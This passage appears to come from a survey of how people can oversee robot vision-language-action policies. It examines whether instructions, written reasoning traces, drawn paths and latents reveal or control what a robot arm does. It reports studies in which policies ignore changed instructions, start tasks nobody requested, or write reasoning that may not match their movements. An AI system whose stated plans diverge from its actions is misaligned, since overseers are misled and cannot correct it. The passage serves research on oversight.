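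Before the arm moves, an overseer of π0 can get at most one second of upcoming movement. Software could draw this movement over the camera image, which would be better than a plan for catching motion errors, since it might show the blade heading for the hand. But it would not show whether the robot was going to open the drawer before picking up the knife, or give the knife to the person afterwards. Many errors in the choice or order of steps happen after that second.

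Rule checkers such as RoboGuard have the same difficulty, because a chunk contains no symbol for "hand the knife to the person" that a rule could refer to. A program can still limit speeds and positions and check the user's instruction. But a harmless instruction such as "put the knife away" would pass that check, and the policy then decides what the robot does.

Because these policies don't write out a plan, a person also can't delete one step and keep the rest. With OpenVLA, the only text a person can edit is the instruction. More detailed instructions can help, as they did in the π0 experiments with a human expert, but the expert then has to do the planning, around 30 times for one table.

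A failure is also harder to explain. An end-to-end policy may misinterpret the request, mistake one object for another, or ignore the word "knife" and do what robots usually did in that scene during training. In all three cases it outputs only a list of numbers, which doesn't show the cause.

The instruction is then the only readable text. If it reliably controlled the robot, an overseer could prevent some goal errors by checking it. Two studies from October 2026 tested how much the instruction controls the robot.

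### Changing the object in the instruction

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used simulated scenes from LIBERO-Object, the part of the LIBERO benchmark in which the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. They kept each scene the same and changed only which item the instruction named, for example from "ketchup" to "milk". The new item was always visible and within reach, and all the items had appeared in training.

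They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will look. They then repeated the test with the two VLAs on a real robot in six scenes. The table shows which object the robot clearly approached or tried to pick up.

| Policy | Setting | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
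| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

These are goal errors that ordinary test scores would not reveal. With the original instructions, all four policies completed at least 98% of the LIBERO-Object tasks. Each training scene usually had the same target object, so a policy could succeed by recognising the scene and ignoring the object's name.

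The policies were somewhat sensitive to language. Jiang and colleagues also replaced whole instructions with random sentences, built from templates that could produce "Find the purple umbrella and bring it to the volcano". π0.5's success rate on the original LIBERO-Object task then fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the robot still did the usual task in most runs even though the instruction no longer described it.

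To look for the new object's name inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the networks' internal activity for the words of the instruction. The probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly, which rules out the explanation that the networks had lost the name altogether. This isn't very surprising, because those words included the name. The result doesn't show that the name reached the part of the network that moves the arm.

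Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the action. For π0.5, the instruction accounted for 26–28% of the measured contribution on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot, with images or joint readings contributing more. In one example, they changed the target from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the network's attention and the gripper both stayed on the tomato sauce. They note that these measurements don't prove what caused the failures.

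A display built on such a probe could mislead an overseer by showing "target: milk" while the arm reaches for the ketchup.

### Starting a task that nobody requested

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied what robots do when they receive no usable instruction. They used LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and turning on a stove, share one kitchen layout. They tested six trained policies from 200 starting positions, changing only the instruction. They counted a robot as holding still if its gripper moved less than 5 centimetres, touched nothing and completed no task.

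With an empty instruction, none of the six policies held still even once. Five of them often went on to complete one of the ten tasks:

| Policy | Completed some task with an empty instruction |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's version | 43.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% |

SmolVLA rarely completed a task, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of the 200 runs. One or two tasks accounted for most of what each of the other policies completed. Jang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which OpenVLA-OFT turned on the stove or put the bowl on it when given an empty or meaningless instruction.

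The usual way of scoring these tests hides the problem because it records only whether the robot completed the task assigned to that starting position. Given an empty instruction, the fine-tuned GR00T completed some task in 63% of runs, but it completed the assigned one in only 6.5%. The lower figure alone could suggest that the robot hardly does anything.

Jang and colleagues trace the behaviour to the training data. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot is still. The training data therefore contains no example in which the right response is to wait.

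On this layout, though, when Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T policies the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, the policies completed that task 92% and 96% of the time. This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, whose GR00T policy almost never switched to the newly named object. The results probably differ because LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in one layout, so a policy can't learn them without using the instruction, while in LIBERO-Object a policy can infer the task from the layout. The same family of models can therefore follow a changed instruction in one scene and ignore it in another. An overseer can't tell which will happen by reading the instruction, and needs to test the policy with changed instructions in the scene where it will work.

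Choosing a task is also different from deciding whether to start one. Jang and colleagues gave both GR00T policies impossible requests such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". The robots moved in all 400 runs, and completed some other task in 61% of runs with one policy and 73% with the other. Someone reading "eat the cream cheese" might expect the robot to do nothing, since a robot arm cannot eat.

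The simplest safeguard is to block all movement when the instruction is empty, but this doesn't cover vague or meaningless instructions. π0.5 also completed a task in 180 of 200 runs when told "do something", and in 173 of 200 when the instruction was "xxx". A microphone that picked up part of a nearby conversation could produce similar input.

Jang and colleagues therefore tried three other methods. They first added the words "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction. This never made a policy hold still, and it cut SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. Any person would understand the added words as a condition for acting, but at most they changed which task the policies attempted.

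A better method compared movements instead of interpreting the words. Before the robot started, a program generated one action chunk for the given instruction and another for an empty one. If the two were nearly the same, it kept the arm still. For five of the policies, this stopped at least 96% of runs with empty, vague or nonsense instructions and wrongly blocked no more than 5% of runs with ordinary instructions. It worked poorly for π0.5, where it let a third of the "xxx" runs through and reduced success on ordinary instructions from 96.0% to 73.5%.

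In the third method, the researchers replaced some of GR00T's training instructions with empty, vague or random text and retrained it to hold still in response. The retrained policies completed no tasks when tested on an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", although in two of three training runs the arm often drifted more than 5 centimetres. But they never held still when an ordinary-looking instruction named an object that wasn't there, and they completed some other task in 66–70% of those tests. They had apparently learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, which is easier than checking whether the task is possible.

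Jang and colleagues ran all their tests in one simulated kitchen, and none of the tasks was dangerous, so the results don't measure how often such robots would hurt anyone. The results do show that an overseer who approves only the instruction can't assume the robot will either do that task or do nothing. Jang and colleagues argue that future policies should be required to state what they are about to do and whether they should start, and that their actions should follow from that statement, but the experiments didn't test such a design. RT-2's "Plan:" line partly met this requirement by giving the next step, but nobody had checked whether the arm's movements depended on it.

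## ECoT and MolmoAct: policies trained to show their reasoning before acting

RT-2's "Plan:" line was a single phrase in one experimental model. In 2024, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues at UC Berkeley, Stanford and the University of Warsaw made written reasoning a central part of a policy's training. Their paper, *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calls the method embodied chain-of-thought, or ECoT. A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. In ECoT, the text also covers where the gripper and the objects are. A VLA that learns to write such a trace before its actions is a reasoning VLA.

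MolmoAct, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, represents its plan as a drawing instead of words. Before each movement, it predicts the path the robot's gripper will take across the camera image.

### What ECoT writes before each movement

ECoT has the same architecture as OpenVLA, and its output ends with the same seven action tokens. The language models inside open VLAs are too small to reason well from prompting alone, so Zawalski and colleagues trained theirs to write its reasoning in six parts, in a fixed order. The table shows a shortened trace from one of their examples.

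| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the mushroom in the white cup |
| Plan | Go to the mushroom, pick it up, go to the cup, put it in |
| Subtask | Go to the cup, because the gripper already holds the mushroom |
| Move | Down, because the cup is below the arm |
| Gripper position | [111, 61] in image coordinates |
| Visible objects | White cup [124, 25, 176, 113], wooden table, and so on |

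The four numbers after "white cup" define a box around the cup in the image. A person objected that the cup was in front of the gripper, so "down" was the wrong move.

SayCan and RT-2 showed only the next step, but ECoT writes the whole remaining plan, so an overseer can also spot steps in the wrong order. The lower lines of ECoT's output, which have no counterpart in a SayCan plan, give the direction the arm is about to move and where the model has located each object in the image.

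### Where the explanations came from

To train the model, Zawalski and colleagues needed recordings with an explanation for every step. They used BridgeData V2, a set of about 60,000 demonstrations in which people controlled a robot arm remotely. It contained images, instructions and movements, but no explanations. Writing them by hand for more than 2.5 million steps was impractical, so the researchers had other models do it, which took seven days.

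One vision-language model described each scene, and an object detector drew boxes around the things in the description. Other vision models located the gripper. A short program produced the "move" labels by comparing the arm's position with its position four steps later. The label was "move left" if the arm had shifted far enough to the left, and "stop" if it had barely moved, as in 27% of cases. Finally, Google's Gemini 1.0 received the instruction, the scene description and the list of moves, and wrote the plan, the current subtask and a reason for each choice.

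The prompt described the arm's movements as the work of an "optimal policy" that had completed the task, and asked Gemini for the reasoning that justified each move. Gemini was therefore explaining movements that had already happened, without any information about what the human operator had been thinking. If the operator went left to avoid a cable that the scene description left out, Gemini might write that the arm went left because the mushroom was there. The prompt also encouraged Gemini to justify the operator's mistakes.

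The plans and reasons in ECoT's training data are reconstructions of why a demonstrator moved, so a policy trained on them learns to write plausible reasons. The "move" labels are more reliable because they come from the arm's measured position. When the robot is running, the policy predicts every line, including the moves. An overseer can compare "move left" with what the arm does next, but has no similar way to check a stated reason.

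### Success with and without the trace

Zawalski and colleagues tested the policies on a real robot arm, with 314 trials per approach. Many tasks involved unfamiliar objects or indirect requests, such as putting "the edible object" in a bowl. The researchers used one camera view that resembled the training data and one that didn't.

| Policy | Familiar view | Unfamiliar view |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, trained on the same robot data | 44% | 30% |
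| RT-2-X, with 55 billion parameters and more robot data | 47% | 48% |
| Version that writes only plans and subtasks | 48% | 48% |
| ECoT | 66% | 64% |

The comparison with OpenVLA is the most informative, because both policies started from the same vision-language model and learned from the same demonstrations. ECoT did better on nearly every kind of task that required generalisation. One exception was putting a mushroom in a tall cup, where ECoT succeeded in 30% of runs from the familiar view and OpenVLA in 80%.

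The version that wrote only plans and subtasks is relevant to oversight because its text most resembles an old-fashioned language plan. From the familiar view, this text raised success by four percentage points over OpenVLA, while the full trace raised it by 22, so most of the gain came with the lines about moves and positions. A developer who cared only about success might therefore keep the coordinates and cut the sentences a person would most want to read.

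A higher success rate also doesn't prove that the robot relies on the text while it acts. Learning to predict plans and bounding boxes may improve the network even if it doesn't write them out at run time, which is why later policies such as ECoT-Lite drop the trace at that stage.

### Reading the trace and correcting it

In one failed run, the robot was supposed to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer. Zawalski and colleagues found from the trace that the model had identified the hammer as a screwdriver. A SayCan-style plan would have read "pick up the screwdriver" and looked correct, but ECoT's trace also links the word to a place in the image. If software had drawn the trace's bounding boxes on the camera image, an overseer could have noticed this goal error before the gripper closed.

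The researchers examined this single example afterward and did not measure how often people catch such errors in time. They also warn that inspecting traces is not "bullet-proof", because the model could write one plan and then deviate from it when choosing the action. They found that traces often correlated strongly with actions, but gave no figure. Even a strong correlation would be only modest reassurance, because mistaking a hammer for a screwdriver could affect both the text and the movement without the text affecting the arm.

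Changing the trace is a better test of its influence on the robot's actions. Zawalski and colleagues tried this on three of the hardest kinds of task, where ECoT alone succeeded 32% of the time. An operator could interrupt each run once and give a correction in ordinary language, such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the trace to fit the correction, and the policy continued with the new trace, which stayed fixed for five steps. With these corrections, the success rate rose to 80%.

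OpenVLA and RT-2-X also received one correction per run, which ChatGPT incorporated into the instruction. On these tasks, neither benefited as much as ECoT did from a correction in its reasoning trace.

The experiment is good evidence that the trace as a whole influences the arm, but weaker evidence that the plan in particular does. ChatGPT was asked to write a new task, plan, subtask and move together. Some corrections, such as "release the mushroom now!", were close to direct commands, so the rewritten "move" line may have caused most of the change in behaviour. An overseer who wanted to delete a dangerous step from the plan would need to know whether that edit alone changes what the robot does. Trinh and colleagues ran their own tests on DeepThinkVLA because, they point out, the papers that introduced editable traces only partly measured the effect of edits.

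The operator could also see the table and step in after the robot had begun to make a mistake. That is soon enough if the robot has misplaced a mushroom, but it may be too late if the robot is handling a knife.

An automatic monitor could intervene sooner. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes TRUST, a model that reads an unfinished trace, estimates whether the reasoning will be correct, and steers the policy toward better text. On difficult cases in AlpaSim, a driving simulator, TRUST reduced the collision rate by 30.4%. The paper measured improvements in reasoning and behaviour separately and found that more correct reasoning did not guarantee better behaviour. A monitor that only scores the text could therefore overstate how much safer the robot has become.

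### The cost of writing

ECoT generates about 350 tokens per step, compared with OpenVLA's seven, which makes the robot much slower. Much of this text hardly changes from one step to the next, and a model can process existing text much faster than it can generate new text, so Zawalski and colleagues tried reusing parts of it.

One version of the policy updated the high-level parts of its reasoning only every five steps. In another, one copy of the model kept rewriting those parts while a second copy used the latest text to choose movements.

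| Method | Success | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| New trace at every step | 63% | None |
| High-level parts fixed for five steps | 72% | 24% |
| Two copies running in parallel | 65% | 40% |

These figures come from only 25 trials per method, so the difference between 63% and 72% is about two trials. The test suggests that reusing text does little harm, but not that it makes the robot more successful. Running two copies also doubles the computing power required.

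Reusing text gives an overseer slightly more time to read it, but the policy may keep using an outdated plan for several more steps. Zawalski and colleagues also tried keeping the object boxes fixed, which made the policy 30–50% faster. In 106 trials from the unfamiliar view, this version succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary version.

ECoT policies fill in every part of a reasoning template, whether or not the task needs it. Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* that such templates can distract a policy with irrelevant information. Their method trains the policy on reasoning that helps predict successful actions. This is sensible for performance, but an overseer may need other information. For example, if no demonstration showed a hand on the table, a sentence about hands would not help predict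 the actions, and the method might discard it.

### MolmoAct's drawn path

Even ECoT's "move left" doesn't specify how far the arm should move or what it will pass on the way. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained MolmoAct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to generate two kinds of spatial information before its action tokens.

It starts with 100 depth tokens, each of which stands for one of 128 learned patterns. Software can turn them into a rough map of how far away the surfaces in the image are. The model then writes a path of up to five points. The first point is the gripper's current position in the image, the last is its expected position at the end of the task, and the others are evenly spaced in time between them. With $I$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction, $d$ for the depth tokens, $\tau$ for the path and $a$ for the action, the model's prediction has three factors:

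$$p(d, \tau, a \mid I, \ell) = p(d \mid I, \ell)\; p(\tau \mid I, \ell, d)\; p(a \mid I, \ell, d, \tau).$$

The last factor shows that the path can influence the action. But as with RT-2's plans, the model still has the image and the instruction, so it could choose an action without using the path.

To make the training paths, Lee and colleagues used a vision-language model to point to the gripper in every frame of a demonstration, then joined the points. Apart from pointing mistakes, these paths record where the gripper went, so they are better grounded than ECoT's reasons, which are Gemini's guesses.

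The points are pairs of numbers between 0 and 255. For "wipe tray with eraser", one training path runs through (206, 171), (190, 193), (89, 145), (107, 145) and (101, 145). Software can draw the path as a line on the camera image so that people can judge it at a glance, which few could do from the numbers alone.

### What a path shows about errors

In the knife task, a line leading to the phone would show a goal error. A line ending at the person instead of the drawer would show a step error, even if the robot had written nothing about handing over the knife. The line also covers the rest of the task, while π0's action chunk covers about a second.

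A path can expose some motion errors that words would miss. If the line stays well clear of the person's hand in the image, a gripper that follows it can't touch the hand, because touching objects appear in the same part of the picture. A line that crosses the hand is harder to interpret, since the gripper might hit the hand or pass safely above or behind it. An overseer who stopped the robot whenever the line crossed a hand would prevent some accidents but also interrupt many harmless movements.

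Even a clear line marks only the gripper, so the knife's blade or the robot's elbow could still hit someone. It doesn't show speed, force, the angle of the wrist or whether the gripper is open. It also has only five points. The demonstrations that Lee and colleagues collected lasted 112 steps on average, so neighbouring points would be about 28 steps apart, or between one and two seconds. The arm could swing toward the hand and back in that time.

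Five points can't show much of a long plan either. The whole knife task would need more, and the line wouldn't show what the gripper does at each point. ECoT's short phrases would be clearer. An overseer would ideally have both the words and the line for a task like this.

### Steering with a line

Lee and colleagues also let users draw their own path. They tested this with a real arm and two bowls, one clean and one dirty. The robot received an ambiguous instruction such as "pick up the bowl" and predicted a path toward one of them. A user then tried to redirect it to the other bowl by drawing a line or rewording the instruction. Lee and colleagues also tested rewording with π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. Each method had 15 trials.

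| Method | Moved toward the right bowl | Grasped it | Lifted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, drawn line | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| MolmoAct, new wording | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| π0-FAST, new wording | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The paper reports a 75% "success rate" for MolmoAct when it is guided by a drawn line, but this is an average score that gives half a point for moving toward the correct bowl. The robot lifted the correct bowl in only 7 of 15 trials. Drawn lines were still clearly better than words at changing the robot's target.

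The comparison somewhat favored lines over words. Participants had to use wording that differed from the training instructions, and a phrase such as "pick up the bowl further" is confusing even for a person. The researchers had also prepared the model for the lines by recording half of the demonstrations along unusual routes to the bowls. The test had no hand or other obstacle to avoid, so it shows that a line can correct a goal error but not that it can prevent a collision.

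When a user draws a line to steer MolmoAct, the software adds it to the camera image instead of editing the model's own path. MolmoAct then outputs an action without writing depth tokens or a path, so steering bypasses the model's spatial reasoning, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that the arm responds to lines in its input, which MolmoAct was trained to do on millions of examples, but not whether the arm follows the model's predicted path when nobody intervenes.

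The robot also had trouble with depth, often drifting toward or away from the camera as it followed the line across the image. A user could draw a line that appeared to take the knife behind someone's hand, and the robot might trace it at the wrong distance. Lee and colleagues suggest using the predicted depth to turn the line into a three-dimensional path, but had not tried this.

### Paths and depth in newer models

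*Guide, Think, Act* (2026) describes a policy that includes a person's spatial guidance in its reasoning trace, along with its plan and the objects it has located. This avoids MolmoAct's shortcut, at least in the design, because the guidance can affect the reasoning as well as the action.

*TrAct* (2026) uses paths to compare possible movements before the robot carries one out. It extends π0.5 to generate several candidate action chunks, each with the paths that a set of points in the image would follow. A second model predicts a video of what each candidate would lead to, and a third scores the videos against the instruction. An overseer could watch the same videos. But the system chooses the movement most likely to complete the task, so a quick route past someone's hand could score well unless the scoring also accounted for safety.

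MolmoAct's successor shows less of its reasoning. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier reasoning policies spent most of the time needed for each action writing the trace. The standard MolmoAct2 produces actions without writing a trace first. A variant, MolmoAct2-Think, still predicts depth tokens, but the process Fang and colleagues describe for it has no drawn path. To save time, the variant updates only the parts of the depth map where the image has changed.

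On LIBERO, MolmoAct2 succeeded 97.2% of the time without any trace, and the Think variant 98.1%, compared with 86.6% for the original MolmoAct. These results show that a policy can score high on these tasks without a trace. They don't show that removing the trace helped, because the new models also had better training data and a different way of generating movements.

An overseer can still turn the Think variant's depth tokens into a map, but the map wouldn't show which object the robot is about to pick up. The tokens' influence on the arm also varies, because Fang and colleagues added a learned control that sets how strongly each layer of the action network uses them. The setting starts close to zero, and training can raise it if the depth information helps the robot imitate the demonstrations.

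## ECoT-Lite and its successors: policies that learn from written reasoning but no longer write it

ECoT's long traces slow the robot down. If the robot needs the text only during training, engineers can remove the delay by having it skip the text when it acts. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, using several training methods they call ECoT-Lite. Four of the seven researchers had also worked on ECoT.

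### Three explanations for why the text helps

One explanation is that writing improves the network's representations, meaning its internal encoding of a scene. A policy that has to write down where the mushroom is must first encode the mushroom's position, and it can then use that information to choose a movement.

The text might also make the task easier to learn. With "move left" in its input, a network can first learn which command goes with those words, and later learn to choose the command from the image alone.

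Alternatively, the content of the reasoning may hardly matter. Each extra token gives the network more computation before it chooses an action, so meaningless tokens might work just as well.

Chen and colleagues designed at least one training method to test each explanation. They used a 1-billion-parameter policy and three versions of LIBERO-90, a set of 90 LIBERO tasks: the standard version, one with objects moved, and one with objects moved and distractors added. Each of nine policies made 13,500 attempts. The table shows average success across the three versions.

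| Training method | How the policy uses the text | Explanation tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VLA | Never sees it | | 67.4% |
| Full ECoT | Writes it in training and at run time | | 76.6% |
| Pre-training | Learns to write traces, then learns only actions | Representations | 72.8% |
| Co-training | Learns traces and actions together, from separate examples | Representations | 69.3% |
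| Reasoning dropout | Writes a trace before the action in some training examples and not in others | Representations | 76.4% |
| Scaffolding | Reads traces in some training examples but never learns to write them | Learning path | 70.3% |
| Thinking tokens | Gets 100, 200 or 300 empty tokens instead | Computation | 63.4–63.9% |

Empty tokens made the policy worse, so extra computation probably isn't why reasoning helps, at least for a network this small. Scaffolding helped a little. Reasoning dropout differs from scaffolding only in that the policy also learns to write the traces, and this added another six percentage points. So most of the benefit in these tests came from learning to write the traces.

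### How reasoning dropout works

In an ordinary ECoT training example, the policy learns to predict the trace $r$ from the image $I$ and instruction $\ell$, and then the action $a$ from all three. Dropout deletes the trace from some of the examples. The policy is then trained on two kinds of loss:

$$-\log p(r \mid I, \ell) - \log p(a \mid I, \ell, r) \quad \text{with the trace,}$$

$$-\log p(a \mid I, \ell) \quad \text{without it.}$$

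The same network learns both tasks, so engineers can switch the trace on or off when the robot is running. Chen and colleagues leave it off to save time.

On the standard version of LIBERO-90, the policy trained with reasoning dropout succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing any reasoning, compared with 90.8% for full ECoT. Letting it write its reasoning at run time made little difference. Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90 is too narrow for the text to matter at run time, because the plan for a given task hardly varies and the policy can memorise it.

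Policies that wrote no trace ran much faster than full ECoT, at 3.5 hertz or more compared with 1 to 1.2. ECoT reached even that speed only on a data-centre graphics card with specially compiled software. On the same desktop card as the other policies, it ran at 0.3 to 0.5 hertz.

### The real robot still benefited from writing

The researchers then ran 444 trials on a real arm, with more varied tasks.

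| Policy | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Full ECoT | 77.5% |
| Reasoning pre-training | 69.4% |
| Reasoning dropout, trace off | 60.4% |
| Ordinary VLA | 50.5% |

Pre-training kept about 70% of ECoT's advantage over the ordinary VLA, and dropout kept a little over a third. With about 110 trials per policy, the gap between ECoT and pre-training could be due to chance, but the gap between ECoT and dropout is harder to explain that way.

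The kinds of failure are more worrying than the averages. With the trace off, the dropout policy mostly failed by picking up the wrong object or hitting an obstacle. When the target was high up, it succeeded in 25% of trials, compared with 58% for full ECoT. In one example, the arm hit a platform and a pot without the trace, but with the trace it lifted high enough to clear them. Writing the text seems to have prevented some goal and motion errors, whether or not anyone read it.

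Chen and colleagues also show successful runs in which the robot's written reasoning contained wrong or invented details, so not every line of the text is reliable.

The ECoT-Lite paper recommends full ECoT when success matters most, and one of the faster methods otherwise. This is reasonable engineering advice, but it treats the written reasoning only as a way to improve performance, not also as a way for people to check the robot. On a narrow set of tasks like LIBERO-90, a developer who followed this advice would have a strong reason to remove the text and almost no reason to keep it.

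### Hiding the trace from the network that moves the robot

Dropout trains one policy to act both with and without text, so its results might reflect the difficulty of learning both. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training two policies on the same data and reasoning traces. The only difference was that the network that produces the movement could read the trace in one policy but not in the other, which they called TacitVLA. They also trained a third policy without traces.

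| Test | No traces in training | TacitVLA | Movement network reads the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, success | 67.6% | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Simulated driving, score | 46.4% | 52.5% | 52.3% |
| Time to an action on LIBERO | 147 ms | 147 ms | 495 ms |

LIBERO-Plus is a harder version of LIBERO that varies conditions such as the camera angle, the lighting and the robot's starting position. On this benchmark, TacitVLA kept nearly all the benefit of the traces without the delay of writing them. This makes sense because the model writes its trace from the same images and instruction that the movement network already uses, so the trace gives that network more computation but no new information.

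Two policies with the same overall driving score may not be equally safe. The car caused a collision in 6.9% of scenes when the policy was trained without traces, 6.7% with TacitVLA and 5.5% when the movement network read the trace. Results varied enough between runs that this could be chance, and the policy that read its trace had slightly more collisions in total, counting those that weren't its fault. Lu and colleagues ran no tests on a physical robot, so their results don't explain why text helped on the real arm.

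TacitVLA can still write a trace while the robot is moving, which Lu and colleagues suggest could help people interpret it. This running commentary might often be right, because the text and the movement both draw on the same vision-language model. But it would arrive after the movement had started, and deleting "pick up the knife" from it would not stop the arm.

Other designs differ in how much reasoning they still write out. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) uses reasoning dropout to let the robot skip some of its written reasoning. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) describes a policy that never writes any. During training, an added component pushes the policy's internal activity toward a numerical encoding of the reasoning for the current phase of the task. Engineers remove this component before deployment, and an overseer cannot make the robot write out its reasoning.

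### Making the text cheaper

Developers can also keep the trace and produce it faster. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, on average, 91.6% of the plan stayed the same from one step to the next in 1,110 robot recordings.

ECoT writes the parts of its reasoning trace one after another. Fast ECoT starts all the parts and the action at once, using text from the previous timestep in place of the lines still being written. In a second version, the robot moves as soon as the action is ready, without waiting for the new text.

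| Method | Time per step | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| ECoT | 5.0 s | 70.3% |
| Fast ECoT | 2.2 s | 80.0% |
| Fast ECoT, without waiting for the text | 0.7 s | 77.5% |

This is good evidence that speed doesn't require removing the text, which remains an input to the action. But the action now depends on an older trace than the one the model is writing, so an overseer's screen would need to show the older one. Outdated text can also affect the movement. On the LIBERO tasks that vary the objects and their layout, the version that doesn't wait succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 83% for the version that does, and Duan and colleagues suspect that old object positions were the cause.

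*ICLR* (2026) reports a similar compromise for a policy with visual traces. The policy did worst when it never produced a trace, but producing one every eight steps worked about as well as producing one at every step and was roughly eight times faster. The test covered one task, with ten attempts per setting.

Ganai and colleagues shorten the trace by selecting what goes into it. Their method, R&B-EnCoRe, trains a model in two roles. In one, it sees the image and instruction $C$, writes a trace $Z$ and chooses an action $A$, as a robot would. In the other, it already knows the right action and writes a trace to explain it. The method then gives each candidate trace a weight:

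$$w(Z) = \frac{p(Z, A \mid C)}{q(Z \mid C, A)}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of writing the trace and then choosing the right action, and $q$ is the probability of writing that trace with the action already known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the pepper is below the gripper" has $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.04$, while a more elaborate explanation has $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.05$. The weights $p/q$ are 0.5 and 0.02, so the method picks the first trace 25 times as often. The second is easy to write in hindsight but unlikely to lead the robot to the action. This weighting addresses a weakness of ECoT's training data, in which Gemini explained movements that had already happened.

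On LIBERO-90, the selected traces cut the text from 257 tokens to 129 and raised the success rate slightly, from 78.6% to 79.5%. On a real arm, they cut the time per step from over five seconds to about three. The longer delay had often caused grasped objects to slip while the robot waited for the next command.

But training on better traces also helps policies that no longer write them. Ganai and colleagues suppressed the text at run time in 468 trials on the real arm. Averaged over nine tasks, the policy trained on selected traces succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for one trained on complete traces and 53% for one trained without any.

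### Which parts of the text help

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, Xiaomi and other institutions, tested the parts of a trace separately. On VLABench, a set of simulated tasks that require more understanding of language, a policy without traces succeeded 19.0% of the time. The table shows how success changed when the policy learned to write only one part of the trace, and when it wrote the whole trace.

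| Text in the trace | Change in success, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 |
| Plan | −0.8 |
| Current subtask | −0.6 |
| Explanation | −1.0 |
| Direction of movement | +4.1 |
| Path across the image | +4.8 |
| All parts, including coordinates | +8.2 |

An overseer would read the goal, plan and subtask lines to catch goal errors and step errors, but on their own these lines slightly reduced success. They helped when combined with the physical details, but a developer who wanted a shorter trace might well cut them first. In a comparison on a real robot, the ECoT researchers had similarly found that plans and subtasks alone helped only a little from the familiar camera view.

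The researchers also found that training on more data with automatically written traces could make a policy worse if it wrote a trace before each action. When they added four more collections of robot recordings to the training data, the policy's success rate fell by 2.2 to 3.6 points across the five parts of VLABench. They blame errors that build up as the model writes. For example, if the trace puts a cup in the wrong place, the action that follows may be wrong too.

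Their own model, ERVLA, therefore uses reasoning dropout and writes no trace at run time. It succeeded on 86.9% of LIBERO-Plus tasks, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without traces. It also improved as the researchers added data. On real robots, it succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 24% for an ECoT policy, but the two models differ in much more than whether they write traces.

In ERVLA, the robot's movement doesn't depend on the text, so a mistake in the text can't spoil it. This also means that an overseer can't correct the movement by correcting the text.

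### Reasoning in latents

Several policies from 2026 still reason before they act, but in latents. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026), for example, moves both written and visual reasoning into latents and produces no text or images at run time.

*Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) compresses a reasoning trace of about 250 tokens into six latents, which cuts the delay by up to 89.3% compared with earlier reasoning VLAs. A second language model, the verbalizer, turns the latents into text. The latents are trained so that the verbalizer assigns higher probability to good traces than to bad ones. The deployed robot doesn't need the verbalizer, but a person can still run it to get a readable explanation.

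The verbalizer's explanation deserves less trust than an ECoT trace. The arm never uses the verbalizer's text, so editing it doesn't change how the arm moves. Because the verbalizer is a language model, it can also write a sensible plan for a kitchen robot with very little information. If its text includes "keep clear of the hand", the phrase may come from the verbalizer's general knowledge rather than the latents.

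Fast-ThinkAct also predicts five points along a path across the camera image, and these may be more useful to an overseer. The model predicts the points from its internal activity at five positions in the sequence, and the network that moves the arm takes the activity at those same positions as input. The path is therefore closer to what controls the robot, but it too is only an output, and the arm could depart from it.

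In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), Wu, Matsushima and Ota describe a policy that produces a few latent vectors before it moves and never turns them into text. They argue that language is too coarse for control, since a step such as "pick up the socks" covers many action chunks. They call the latents "verifiable", meaning that another copy of the model can use them to predict the right actions, not that a person can check them.

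They plotted the latents in two dimensions. While a robot was looking for green socks, people threw other objects onto the table. The latents stayed in one region until the socks appeared, then jumped to another. In a second test, someone threw the socks from the left side to the right during the task, and the latents moved toward the pattern of runs in which the socks had started on the right. An engineer could use such a plot to see whether the robot had registered its target, but would need earlier runs for comparison, and the plot would be hard to read in a situation the robot had never met.

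### When a robot can't do without the text

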